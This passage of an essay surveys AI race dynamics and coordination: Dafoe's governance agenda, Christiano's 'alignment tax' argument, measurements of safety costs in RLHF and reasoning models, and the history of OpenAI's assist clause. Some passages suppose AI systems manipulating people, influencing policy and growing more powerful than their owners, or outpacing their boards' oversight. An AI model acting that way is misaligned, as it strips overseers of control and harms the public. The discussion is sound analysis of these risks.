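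In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published in May as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he explained how those effects might arise. A country that does not consider AI strategically important still has to worry if it thinks a rival does, because the rival may take risks to get ahead. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world", which news media repeated around the world. Dafoe said that Putin had apparently made it off the cuff while congratulating students on their science projects. Putin had also promised in the same remarks that Russia would share its AI with the world, because a race would be dangerous, but that promise received much less attention.

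Whether talk can cause a race depends on what the competitors want. In an invented example, two countries each get 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each would rather hold back if the other does. If *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If a few alarming speeches lower both countries' estimates of *p* from 60% to 40%, they will start a race that neither country wanted.

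If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each country does better by racing, whatever it believes about the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and calmer language would not prevent the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to advocates of racing and rejects it, arguing that they overestimate the gains and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The case for careful language is therefore strongest among people who already doubt that winning would be worth much.

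Race talk can also do harm within a country. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), drawing on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, says that ethical considerations begin to look like "impediments". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives two American examples. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules, and President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI on the grounds that it threatened American technological leadership. Politicians who dislike regulation might have opposed it anyway, so these examples are better evidence of how people use the rhetoric than of its effect. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes large technology companies promoting the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements,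 industry papers and congressional hearings.

It is hard to warn about a race without using the word. Dafoe uses it repeatedly, including in the heading "Race Dynamics". He gave Wiblin an example of a statement that isn't inflammatory, a remark by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind about avoiding a "harmful race to the finish" in which safety gets cut. Hassabis also uses the word, but he describes the race as a shared problem and names no opponent. In slides for a talk, posted on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh listed some alternatives for discussion, including a joint project to develop AGI and a global agreement to share its benefits. He was still asking how people should talk about an AGI race at all. The question was still being discussed in June 2026, when the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge published a collection of essays against treating AI as a zero-sum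 competition.

### From norms to institutions

Dafoe ranks the political remedies for a race by how explicit and formal they are. Norms, the least formal, involve a rough mutual understanding of which observable actions are unacceptable and what will happen to those who take them. They can arise without anyone signing anything, but they tend to be crude and may target the wrong behaviour. Agreements, sometimes called soft law, are more explicit. Treaties can specify in detail what counts as compliance and how the parties will enforce it, but they take more cooperation to achieve. Institutions such as the World Trade Organization add a permanent staff who can settle ambiguous cases, verify compliance, help with later negotiations and sometimes enforce the rules.

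By this standard, the Asilomar principle on racing barely counts as a norm, and OpenAI's assist clause lacks the institution Dafoe would want for settling ambiguous cases.

He observes that international cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak bilateral or regional treaties, and ends with institutions. This usually takes a long time. In his opening scenario the world has 6 to 24 months, so states would have to do most of this work before they could see what they were regulating. He also mentions cyber weapons as a possible example of a technology that arms control agreements can do little to restrain.

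### Six conditions for cooperation

Dafoe offers six conjectures about what would make international cooperation on transformative AI more likely and compares AI with other fields on each.

| Cooperation is more likely when | Dafoe's judgement of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1. The parties see a strong shared interest in an agreement and little to gain from acting alone | Possibly better than other fields, if they come to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk and cooperation as tremendously beneficial |
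| 2. They otherwise trust each other | Possibly better, because China and the West were on relatively cooperative terms compared with the parties to other arms races |
| 3. They agree on what compliance consists of, which is easier if the agreement is simple, appealing and stable | Worse |
| 4. Anyone can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Worse, though technical work might help |
| 5. A party loses little if another breaks the agreement | Worse, though technical work might help |
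| 6. The parties otherwise have little incentive to break it | Worse |

Dafoe doesn't explain the four unfavourable judgements in that passage, but other parts of his work suggest the reasons. People who cannot agree whether safety adds 5% or 500% to the cost of a system will have trouble agreeing on what a safe developer must do (condition 3). Verification (condition 4) is hard because AI is so general. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that some steps in producing nuclear energy make sense only for a country that is considering a bomb, so inspectors know where to look. By contrast, a company can often repurpose an AI system built for a harmless task to do something dangerous.

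For condition 5, Dafoe considers "breakout time", the period between breaking an agreement and gaining a dangerous advantage from it. A long breakout time gives the other parties a chance to respond. Sudden progress in AI would make breakout times short, and he devotes several pages of the agenda to why it might happen, for example because a single new method unlocks many abilities. Condition 6 is hard to meet in any race because being ahead brings large gains.

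The two favourable judgements are open to doubt. Condition 1 depends on what the parties come to believe, and in 2018 few governments believed that racing could end in human extinction. In his Boston talk, Dafoe recalled that President Obama, when asked about superintelligence, hesitated and then said his advisers did not consider it a pressing concern. Conditions 1 and 6 may also be hard to satisfy together, since a technology powerful enough to make cooperation very valuable would probably make cheating valuable too.

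Condition 2 was a judgement about the situation at the time of writing, as Dafoe acknowledges with the word "currently". Elsewhere in the agenda he reports fears in America and Europe that China was extracting technology from Western firms by unfair means, and says this was arguably the motive for President Trump's trade war. The comparison with other arms races also sets a low standard. China and the United States traded far more than the Soviet Union and the United States did during the Cold War, but this did not mean they trusted each other over military technology.

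Dafoe presents the six conditions as things that make cooperation more likely and does not claim that an agreement needs all of them, so it would be a mistake to simply count four against two. Some of the conditions can also be improved. He thinks there may be "creative technical possibilities" for making compliance easier to verify and breaches less dangerous, and recommends working on them immediately.

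### Four kinds of international authority

Third parties could supply some of the missing conditions, and Dafoe describes four models in order of increasing power. The weakest is an international safety agency that sets standards. It would have no inspectors or power to punish, but it would establish common knowledge of what counts as compliance, as condition 3 requires. Dafoe calls this model "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", the agenda's most confident statement about cooperation.

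A stronger agency would also check whether states follow the standards and rule on violations. It could then authorise other states to impose sanctions, but could not impose any itself. Dafoe compares this arrangement to the WTO and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would work only if the agency could detect violations and if enough states were willing to punish a powerful offender even when doing so hurt them too.

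In the next model, the agency can enforce cooperation itself, so it does not depend on its members' courage. But great powers would have to accept an organisation that could coerce them.

Under the most ambitious model, an international authority sufficiently independent of the great powers would develop strategic AI and hold a monopoly on it. If this worked, it would end the race, because there would be only one project. The authority would also be extraordinarily powerful, and Dafoe asks how to build a government that cannot slide into totalitarianism, one of his four catastrophes. In Boston he suggested that any regime for developing advanced AI should have a written constitution committed to the common good, enough transparency for citizens to see whether the regime followed it, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders.

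The precedent for this authority is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed international control over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it failed. Dafoe largely blames Stalin and the Soviet Union, and says the episode was not a clean test of whether binding international control can work. That is a fair point, but an authority over AI would also need the consent of governments that distrust one another, and some of them may be no easier to persuade than Stalin was.

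AI also has no obvious equivalent of uranium for the authority to own. Computing hardware is the most likely candidate, and Dafoe asks about restricting access to it, but ordinary businesses need computers, which was never true of enriched uranium. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that describe traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI and propose other models, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. The standards agency avoids most of these difficulties because it does not need to control anything.

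### How achievable Dafoe thought coordination was

Dafoe ruled out an agreement to stop AI progress. When someone in Boston asked why the world should not refrain from building something that might cause extinction, he answered that AI could also cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, and that stopping its progress was "politically infeasible" in any case. He also warned that the people who hold power may reject an ideal proposal, so any workable regime would need their support.

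He was optimistic about the rest partly by temperament. He told Wiblin that he was "dispositionally optimistic" and that one probably needs to be to do this work, but that it was hard to form confident beliefs about how difficult the challenge would be. He took some encouragement from the fact that many of today's nations were once warring regions or tribes. He admitted that he might be hopeful "just for literary reasons", because the story seemed to be heading for a difficult victory.

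Dafoe also allows that rivals may fail to agree. He asks whether one side could instead escape a race by assembling a winning coalition, or whether one or several racers could stabilise the world by themselves without risking catastrophe. He considers common safety standards feasible and a complete halt infeasible, and leaves open whether states could achieve anything in between.

He was much surer that coordination was necessary. The right institutions, he writes, are "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks, and without them it may take "a technical miracle" to get through safely. This seems to conflict with his list of views about the cost of safety. If safety adds only a few per cent to the cost of a system and customers don't all choose the fastest product, developers might take adequate precautions without a treaty, and reducing the cost of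 safety to that level would not be a miracle. The two passages are easier to reconcile if the miracle has to deal with all four catastrophes. Low-cost alignment would make a race to build AGI much less dangerous, but a dictator could use a perfectly aligned system to stay in power, and two great powers could still go to war over who has the better system.

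## The prosaic alignment view of coordination, 2016–2018

Paul Christiano worked on the cost of making AI safe. If developers could align a powerful AI system at almost no extra expense, they would need far less of the international arrangements that Dafoe described. Christiano began setting out this argument on his blog before he finished his doctorate in 2017 and went to work on alignment at OpenAI.

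In an essay of 19 November 2016, he considered "prosaic" AGI, which developers would build with methods like those they already had, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and higher if AGI came soon. He thought it a good case to study because researchers already knew roughly how such a system would work and could start working on its alignment immediately. If the problem turned out to be easy, they would find out quickly and could move on.

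### Why an expensive technique requires an agreement

Christiano expected developers to train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it a high score. His example was an automated company that maximises its own profit. Profit is easy to measure, but nobody knew how to measure whether a system was pursuing what people want. Such a company might make cheaper goods than human firms, but it might also manipulate people and influence government policy. In time it could become more powerful than its owners or the police.

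Developers could avoid this by handicapping their systems enough to keep control of them. But anyone who handicapped their systems less would gain an economic advantage, and Christiano feared that even a few defectors could rapidly overtake the careful majority. He gives no figures, but suppose, as an invented example, that careless developers hold 5% of the world's AI resources and double their hardware, staff and money every year, while careful developers hold the rest. If caution limits the careful developers to 50% growth a year, the careless ones catch up in about ten years. If the careful developers can grow by 90% a year, catching up takes about 57 years. With the same number of defectors, a technique that slows careful developers less therefore gives them much longer to respond.

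Christiano generalized the argument in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, first published in 2017. Anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, he remarks, so he focuses on how much a developer has to sacrifice for safety. He calls an alignment technique competitive if it adds very little overhead and doesn't restrict which methods a developer can use. A developer that adopted an uncompetitive technique alone would fall behind, and the most efficient systems would come from whoever accepted the largest risk of catastrophe, or from people who wanted an unaligned AI.

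Governments could require everybody to use the expensive technique. Christiano thought that enforcing such a rule within one country was "already a huge headache" and that doing so internationally would be worse, because a cautious country could fall behind a less cautious one.

How much a leading developer can give up for alignment depends on how far ahead it is. Bostrom had considered a developer with a year's lead, which could spend months on safety work. In a 2018 interview with Robert Wiblin, Christiano thought it more likely that the first developers of very capable AI would find themselves surrounded by systems almost as good, without "much breathing room". In the race model with enmity at 0.5, a leader 0.2 ahead takes full precautions if each point of safety reduces its capability by no more than 0.4 points. With a lead of 0.02, the limit falls to 0.04 points. If leads are narrow,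 safety therefore depends on alignment reducing capability very little, or on an agreement among developers.

### A test for alignment techniques

Christiano proposed a strict test of success. As AI systems become more powerful, the share of resources that developers spend on alignment should approach zero, counting both research and the extra resources needed to run the system.

The table compares two invented techniques. One always takes 1% of a project's resources, and the other takes the square root of the total.

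| Total resources | Technique that always takes 1% | Technique that takes the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 (1%) | 10 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |

The square-root technique passes, although its overhead is ten times as large at the start. The other fails, although most governments would presumably accept an overhead of 1%. Christiano wanted a standard for research, not a test of which techniques society would accept. Researchers can fairly easily see that a technique is uncompetitive, for example because it forbids a method that developers find useful, but it is very hard to predict how uncompetitive it will be in the future. A researcher who settles for a technique whose overhead is probably low enough can easily be too optimistic, and a stricter standard makes self-deception harder.

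He also wanted techniques to be scalable, meaning that they keep working as the underlying AI improves. Otherwise, developers need new alignment research to keep their systems aligned, and they have to choose between safety and speed each time capabilities improve. He admitted that these demands might be impossible to meet. In that case he wanted to understand exactly why, partly so that people could build institutions to deal with whatever alignment research couldn't solve.

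### Whether Christiano expected coordination to fail

Christiano wanted alignment to involve little loss of performance, but his texts don't support the common summary that he wanted this because he expected coordination to fail. In the 2016 essay he describes the situation in which everyone has to agree to use handicapped systems, and writes that "we could probably handle this situation". He still didn't want to depend entirely on such an agreement, because the situation carried "a significant risk of trouble" and he thought that few other events could permanently damage humanity's future.

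*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* is more explicit. Christiano expects that society "will be able and willing to pay some efficiency cost" for reliable alignment. A higher cost makes the coordination problem harder, and he wants researchers to make that problem "as easy as possible". This advice suggests he thought coordination was possible, since making the problem easier would otherwise be of little use.

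The best evidence for the common summary is in Christiano's interview with Wiblin, where he said that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". He argued that people who could keep what they owned without competing could develop AI slowly and carefully, but that in reality whoever develops technology faster tends to end up with more of the world's resources, even if nobody fights. But he added that most people want to be richer next year whether or not they have rivals, so without competition the problem might still be about a third as large. He was also "very uncertain" whether developers could agree to avoid a race to the bottom on safety, and pessimistic about any serious agreement that relied on trust alone.

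Christiano was uncertain but did not predict failure, and he had thought in some detail about how an agreement might work. He saw verification as the main obstacle. A firm could show a rival all the code running on its computers without proving much, because the real research might be going on elsewhere. To convince the rival, the firm might have to reveal so much that the rival could copy its work.

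Christiano described two ways to deal with this. Firms could keep competing while accepting monitors and protecting whistleblowers, which requires a balance between revealing too little and too much. Or they could let all the information leak and in effect develop AI together. They would then need to compensate the leader for its lost advantage, unless it gave that up willingly to reduce the risk. Christiano thought the second arrangement would be hard to reach if the United States and China each believed it was ahead, and easy if each believed it was behind. He had also written about how a company might organise itself in advance so that outsiders could later check its promises, and knew of no company that had tried.

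Wiblin asked how much of the variation in how AI turns out depends on technical work and how much on the behaviour of firms and governments. Christiano thought the difficulty of the alignment problem mattered most. Next was how people behave, including whether they can reach agreements, which he ranked above technical research done in advance. He worked on the research anyway because he thought an extra person or dollar would achieve more there. Increasing the amount of research by 10% would be "incredibly cheap", whereas a similar change in people's behaviour would be "a kind of epic project".

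### Coordination in the end

In *Handling destructive technology*, published five days before the essay on prosaic AGI, Christiano (2016) argued that humanity will need global coordination whether or not it solves alignment. He thought AI was unlikely to be the last technology that could do enormous damage. If humanity learns to control all such technologies before it builds AGI, nobody will build an unsafe AGI. Otherwise, he argued, some later invention will destroy humanity even if its AI systems are safe. He therefore described solving alignment as "delaying the inevitable", but still thought it valuable. In *my recent posts*, his roundup of his writing, he describes *Handling destructive technology* as explaining the upside of AI control in a world that will eventually need a "singleton", a single body able to make decisions for everyone.

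The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. In a later discussion with the cryptographer Wei Dai, Christiano gave what he called a very crude model. Let *P*₁ be the probability that humanity coordinates before it builds AI that would be catastrophic without alignment. Let *P*₂ be the probability that it coordinates before the next destructive technology after that. If no such technology is coming, solving alignment improves humanity's chances by 1 − *P*₁. If one is coming, it improves them by only *P*₂ − *P*₁. Christiano argued that

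*P*₂ − *P*₁ ≥ ½ (1 − *P*₁).

If *P*₁ is 20%, for example, *P*₂ has to be at least 60%. The inequality means that a world which failed to coordinate before advanced AI has at least an even chance of coordinating afterwards, in time for the next danger. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Christiano expected coordination to fail. Dai thought the figure "really high". He read the essay as arguing only that AI could help coordination as much as it helped people invent destructive technology, and he didn't see how an even chance followed. His objection was reasonable, because helping both equally doesn't establish whether coordination or the destructive technology will come first.

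Christiano also imagined how successful control might work, with a single agency holding a monopoly on advanced technology much as a modern state holds a monopoly on force. The agency would guard chip factories and data centres, and would need to watch only for groups large enough to build a parallel industry, which he thought possible without especially invasive surveillance. Several readers called this a nightmare and compared it to Maoist China. Christiano replied that he had written only that we can imagine such a world, and had not recommended it. Dafoe later raised a similar worry about a world authority with a monopoly on AI.

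### Other researchers' pessimism

The clearest pessimists in these debates came from outside prosaic alignment research, and they mostly doubted that alignment could be made cheap. Dai thought that a system aligned with complicated human values would itself be more complicated than an unaligned one, and so would cost more to design, maintain and secure. He expected researchers to find many messy reasons why competitive alignment took longer and cost more, but doubted they would find a fundamental reason why it was impossible. He concluded that people should also pursue approaches that didn't depend on making alignment competitive.

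Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley were more pessimistic about prosaic methods. According to Christiano, many of them thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Dai said that Christiano wanted aligned systems to match unaligned ones built by the same mainstream methods, while MIRI wanted them to outperform those systems. He suggested that Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, might want this because he was pessimistic about what would happen if aligned systems only kept pace. That pessimism is closer to the view people attribute to Christiano, although it is only Dai's guess about Soares.

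Christiano argued that even if prosaic alignment was infeasible, humanity needed to know as early as possible, because it couldn't catch up on alignment after building AGI and would have to rely on coordination. He thought AI researchers probably wouldn't talk seriously about the coordination required without strong evidence of infeasibility, so even failed alignment research could help bring it about. MIRI has since moved towards coordination without waiting for proof that alignment is infeasible. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes four courses the world could take. The institute favours an international "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, followed by a halt.

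### Comparison with the governance authors

Christiano and the governance authors agreed that the amount of coordination developers need depends on how much effort or performance they must give up for safety. Dafoe's safety production function, which relates effort to safety, describes much the same quantity as Christiano's competitiveness. Bostrom's example of a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one is an extreme case of an uncompetitive technique.

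Bostrom, Dafoe and Christiano disagreed about what to work on. In terms of the race model, Bostrom looked for ways to preserve the leader's margin and lower the enmity between developers, while Dafoe looked for institutions that would change what developers gain by racing. Christiano wanted to reduce how much developers give up by making their AI safe, leaving margins and enmity as they were. In a 2019 talk, he called this sacrifice the "alignment tax" and distinguished reducing the tax from paying it. Alignment researchers reduce it by finding techniques that require less sacrifice. Developers pay it if they care enough, or if they can agree that everyone will.

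Progress in alignment research and progress in coordination add up. Suppose that alignment increases the cost of a system by 60% and that developers can agree to accept an increase of 20%. Researchers could close the gap alone by cutting the added cost by two thirds, and negotiators could close it alone by tripling the increase that developers will accept. If they met at 35% instead, each group would have much less to do.

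Dafoe and Christiano also disagreed about which remedy was more dependable. Dafoe thought that without the right institutions humanity might need "a technical miracle". Christiano saw no fundamental obstacle to competitive alignment and thought there was a significant chance it was feasible. A developer can use a low-overhead technique without trusting anyone, while an agreement can collapse years after everyone has signed it. But no such technique existed in 2016. Christiano described the available ideas as research projects with an unpredictable and possibly long timetable, and the same is true of treaties.

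Relying on either one would have been reckless. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes this case against people who dismiss restraint altogether, arguing that if humanity can survive only by slowing AI down, their plan amounts to dying. It recommends "building the brakes", so that governments and developers can slow down if the evidence for doing so gets stronger. Christiano's position is compatible with this, because he wanted the brakes to be needed less often and to be easier to apply.

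The disagreement was also partly a division of labour among people who knew each other. Christiano worked at OpenAI in 2018, the year it published its Charter, and co-wrote a paper on alignment with Dario Amodei, the chief advocate of the assist clause. In an interview, Filan (2021) introduced Christiano as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe had written his agenda.

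Christiano worked at OpenAI, but the company may not have shared his strategy. In *confused about ai research as a means of addressing ai risk*, a forum discussion from 2019, one participant inferred that OpenAI's goal was to make AGI that was both aligned and competitive enough to become widespread. Another thought this seemed right but didn't know how far Christiano's view represented the company's. Dafoe later moved closer to the technical side. He co-wrote a Google DeepMind paper (Kenton, Orr and colleagues, 2025) that lists structural risks as one of four kinds of danger from AGI but concentrates on technical defences against misuse and misalignment.

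### Problems that cheap alignment leaves

Alignment that takes few extra resources does nothing to stop people from misusing AI and may even make misuse worse, since an attacker also benefits from a reliable tool. Christiano's argument therefore does not replace the recommendations in the report on malicious uses.

Competition between aligned systems is a harder case. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a future in which company boards hand management to automated chief executives. Each system faithfully follows its board's instructions, including the instruction to move faster than the board can track, because competitors are doing the same. The systems make many trade-offs the boards would rather avoid. Every board wishes everyone would slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

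Christiano replied that better alignment would largely solve the problem in the story. The companies in it adopt less well aligned systems because those systems are more capable, and a lower alignment tax would change that choice. He also pointed out that the shareholders end up unable to collect profits from their own firms, which would be strange if the machines were doing what their owners want. He expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to be very similar to coordination among people, so he generally preferred improving existing institutions to studying how artificial agents interact.

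Critch answered that developers will make a system reliable enough to serve its owners' competitive interests and then deploy it, but that they have no similar reason to make it reliable enough for a world in which everyone else has one too. He and Christiano agreed that alignment and cooperation both matter, but they didn't settle how much progress on one would achieve without the other. Christiano's reply works well against the particular story, in which the owners lose out, but it is weaker where the owners get what they want and other people are harmed, as with pollution.

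The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* imagines a standoff between AI systems like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, and argues that alignment doesn't sufficiently address it. Each system might be loyal to its own side. Christiano had told Wiblin that he expected AI systems to be better than people at finding compromises that avoid war, at least in the long run. He conceded that in the short run they might become good at fighting before they became good at diplomacy.

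Developers may also fail to use a technique that exists. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a leading developer who knows how to align a superintelligent system but skips the work because it takes time and a competitor is close. Christiano would count that delay as a disadvantage of the technique, so by his standard the alignment problem in this example is only partly solved. His standard is consistent but broad, since a competitive technique must require little extra money, computing power and time, and sacrifice little performance, for a developer who may be only weeks ahead.

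### Measurements of the alignment tax

In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Christiano co-wrote the paper. People rated the model's answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI greatly reduced these declines by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. The reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3.

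For OpenAI's customers, the alignment tax was arguably negative, because people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A developer doesn't need an agreement with its competitors to adopt a technique that makes its product more popular. But Christiano was most worried about systems whose work humans can't evaluate, and a helpful chatbot was an easy case because people could read its answers and judge them.

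Later researchers measured the losses more systematically. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of the alignment tax to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study, which found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different models, was the best remedy they tried. According to the survey, a slight loss remained even after such remedies.

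From 2025 much of this research concerned reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes an experiment that gave such models further training on one of two sets of safety examples. Both sets reduced harmful output but also made the models' reasoning less accurate. According to the survey, the set that improved safety more also damaged the models' general abilities more. Dafoe and Christiano had both worried about this steep trade-off, though the experiment used simple, standard safety training.

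*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives a precise definition. If *J*(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and *J*(θ) its performance afterwards, the change is

Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀),

and the model has paid a tax when Δ is negative. A model that solved 80% of a set of problems before the training and 75% afterwards has paid five percentage points. A tax of zero is possible on this definition, and the paper proposes a training method intended to achieve it, using examples of moderate difficulty and rewards that a program can check. The 2025 survey, by contrast, defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. That wording assumes an answer to the question that Christiano wanted researchers to investigate.

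Neither definition covers all of his alignment tax. Both leave out computing costs, staff and delay, and a developer a few weeks ahead of its rivals may care more about a month's delay for testing than about losing five points on a mathematics test. The experiments also mostly train models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal prevents misuse by declining to do what the user wants, so we can learn only a little from these experiments about the alignment tax of making a system faithfully pursue its operator's aims.

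The trade-off also works in the other direction. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which training on examples of step-by-step reasoning made a model much less safe. A developer that aligns a model and then improves its reasoning may therefore have to align it again, and Christiano hoped scalable techniques would avoid this repeated work. Other studies have tried to reduce the trade-off, for instance by using shorter reasoning in the safety examples or by not changing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

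*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a simpler approach. The researchers added synthetic text to a model's initial training data so that it would tend to behave well even before later safety training. They needed no new algorithm or model design, and the effect on general capabilities appeared marginal. They recommend fitting safety techniques into developers' existing training, because developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to add and do little harm to performance.

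## What became of OpenAI's promise

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell when it published its Charter in April 2018. Fifteen months later, it had investors and a commercial partner who stood to lose money if it stopped competing. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and that Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in it. By 2024, Microsoft's total investment had passed $13 billion.

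Some of the terms protected OpenAI's freedom to stop competing. Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times its initial investment. The cap limited what investors could lose if OpenAI withdrew, but an investor who had put in $1 billion and saw a 5% chance of reaching the cap would still lose an expected $5 billion. The cap therefore weakened the motive to race mainly in the extreme case where AGI earned more than any company ever had.

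Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were also to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. In a July 2019 announcement, quoted in Willison's history of this provision, OpenAI wrote that building a product "would mean changing our focus" and that it would instead license some "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI could therefore build AGI and never sell it. But the assist clause would typically apply up to two years before AGI, when Microsoft's rights were still in force. OpenAI would have had to help a rival with technology that Microsoft was paying for, and Microsoft reportedly held a veto over a merger, the fullest form of help.

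OpenAI changed its focus. After it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, keeping its promise to "stop competing" would have affected millions of customers as well as a few dozen researchers.

### Anthropic, and the clause as a safeguard

Dario Amodei, the clause's chief advocate, had left by then to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Anthropic became the competitor most likely to qualify for OpenAI's help, since its founders had worked under the Charter and shared OpenAI's stated fear of a late race. But OpenAI would then be stepping aside for people who had chosen to leave. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the "intense rivalry" between the two companies. If so, Anthropic helped bring about the kind of race that the promise was meant to prevent.

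OpenAI still cited the clause in February 2023, in "Planning for AGI and beyond", as one of three ways its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The other two were the profit cap and the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit could override the for-profit's interests and even cancel its obligations to shareholders if safety required it. In the same post, OpenAI called for independent audits before new systems were released and said AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

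The post describes the clause as "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". This is a little weaker than the Charter, under which OpenAI would assist the rival's whole project. A company could lend safety researchers to a competitor and call that advancing safety while still selling rival products.

### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival nine months later, after its board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Reuters reported within days that the directors had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he had declined both proposals.

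Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, gave a somewhat different account in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but didn't know whether his fellow director Helen Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He said he was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors as more supportive. He said the talks ended soon because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. In both accounts, the directors considered a merger and Anthropic didn't go ahead with it, but it remains unclear who proposed it.

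No one invoked the assist clause in either account, and its conditions would have been hard to meet. The directors were looking for new leadership after losing trust in Altman, and they hadn't announced that Anthropic was about to build AGI first. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would keep its promise.

Altman's removal in 2023 shows what a board would face if it tried to keep the promise. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, a wealthy partner that was ready to hire them all, and he was back as chief executive within five days. A board that ordered its laboratory to stop competing couldn't make the staff work for the rival. An orderly withdrawal would need the employees' support, which the Charter doesn't mention.

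### The restructuring of 2025

Investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024. The money would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business without profit caps. That December, OpenAI proposed separating the company from the nonprofit, which would run charitable projects in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated changes to the plan and let a revised version go ahead in October 2025.

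Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the proposal and the outcome. The rows that matter most to the promise are these:

| | 2019–2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
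| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
| Are investors' profits capped? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the assist clause apply? | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |

OpenAI cited three safeguards in 2023. The profit cap is now gone, the nonprofit's control is narrower, and the assist clause in OpenAI's Charter is the only one whose wording is unchanged. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

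How much the concession matters depends on one sentence in the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Under that sentence, the new company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a business that must consider interests besides those of its shareholders.) OpenAI is clearly obliged to publish the Charter. Arguably, it must also follow the Charter, since it told the state that it will use these principles.

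But the agreement doesn't place the same restrictions on changing the Charter as on changing the mission, which requires the nonprofit's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorney general. Not For Private Gain concluded that the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't there. Tyler Whitmer co-signed this assessment, so the summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours goes further than his own coalition's analysis when it calls the clause "binding".

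A different paragraph may give the promise more force by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. The assist clause appears in the Charter under "Long-term safety", and its stated purpose is to leave time for precautions, so deciding whether to invoke it looks like a safety decision. If it is, the directors couldn't refuse to step aside on the ground that shareholders would lose money, but they could still refuse if they thought the mission required OpenAI to win.

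The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays. However, the agreement gives the committee no express power to order the company to help a competitor, which would go much further than halting a release. The whole nonprofit board would have to approve a merger that changed control of the company.

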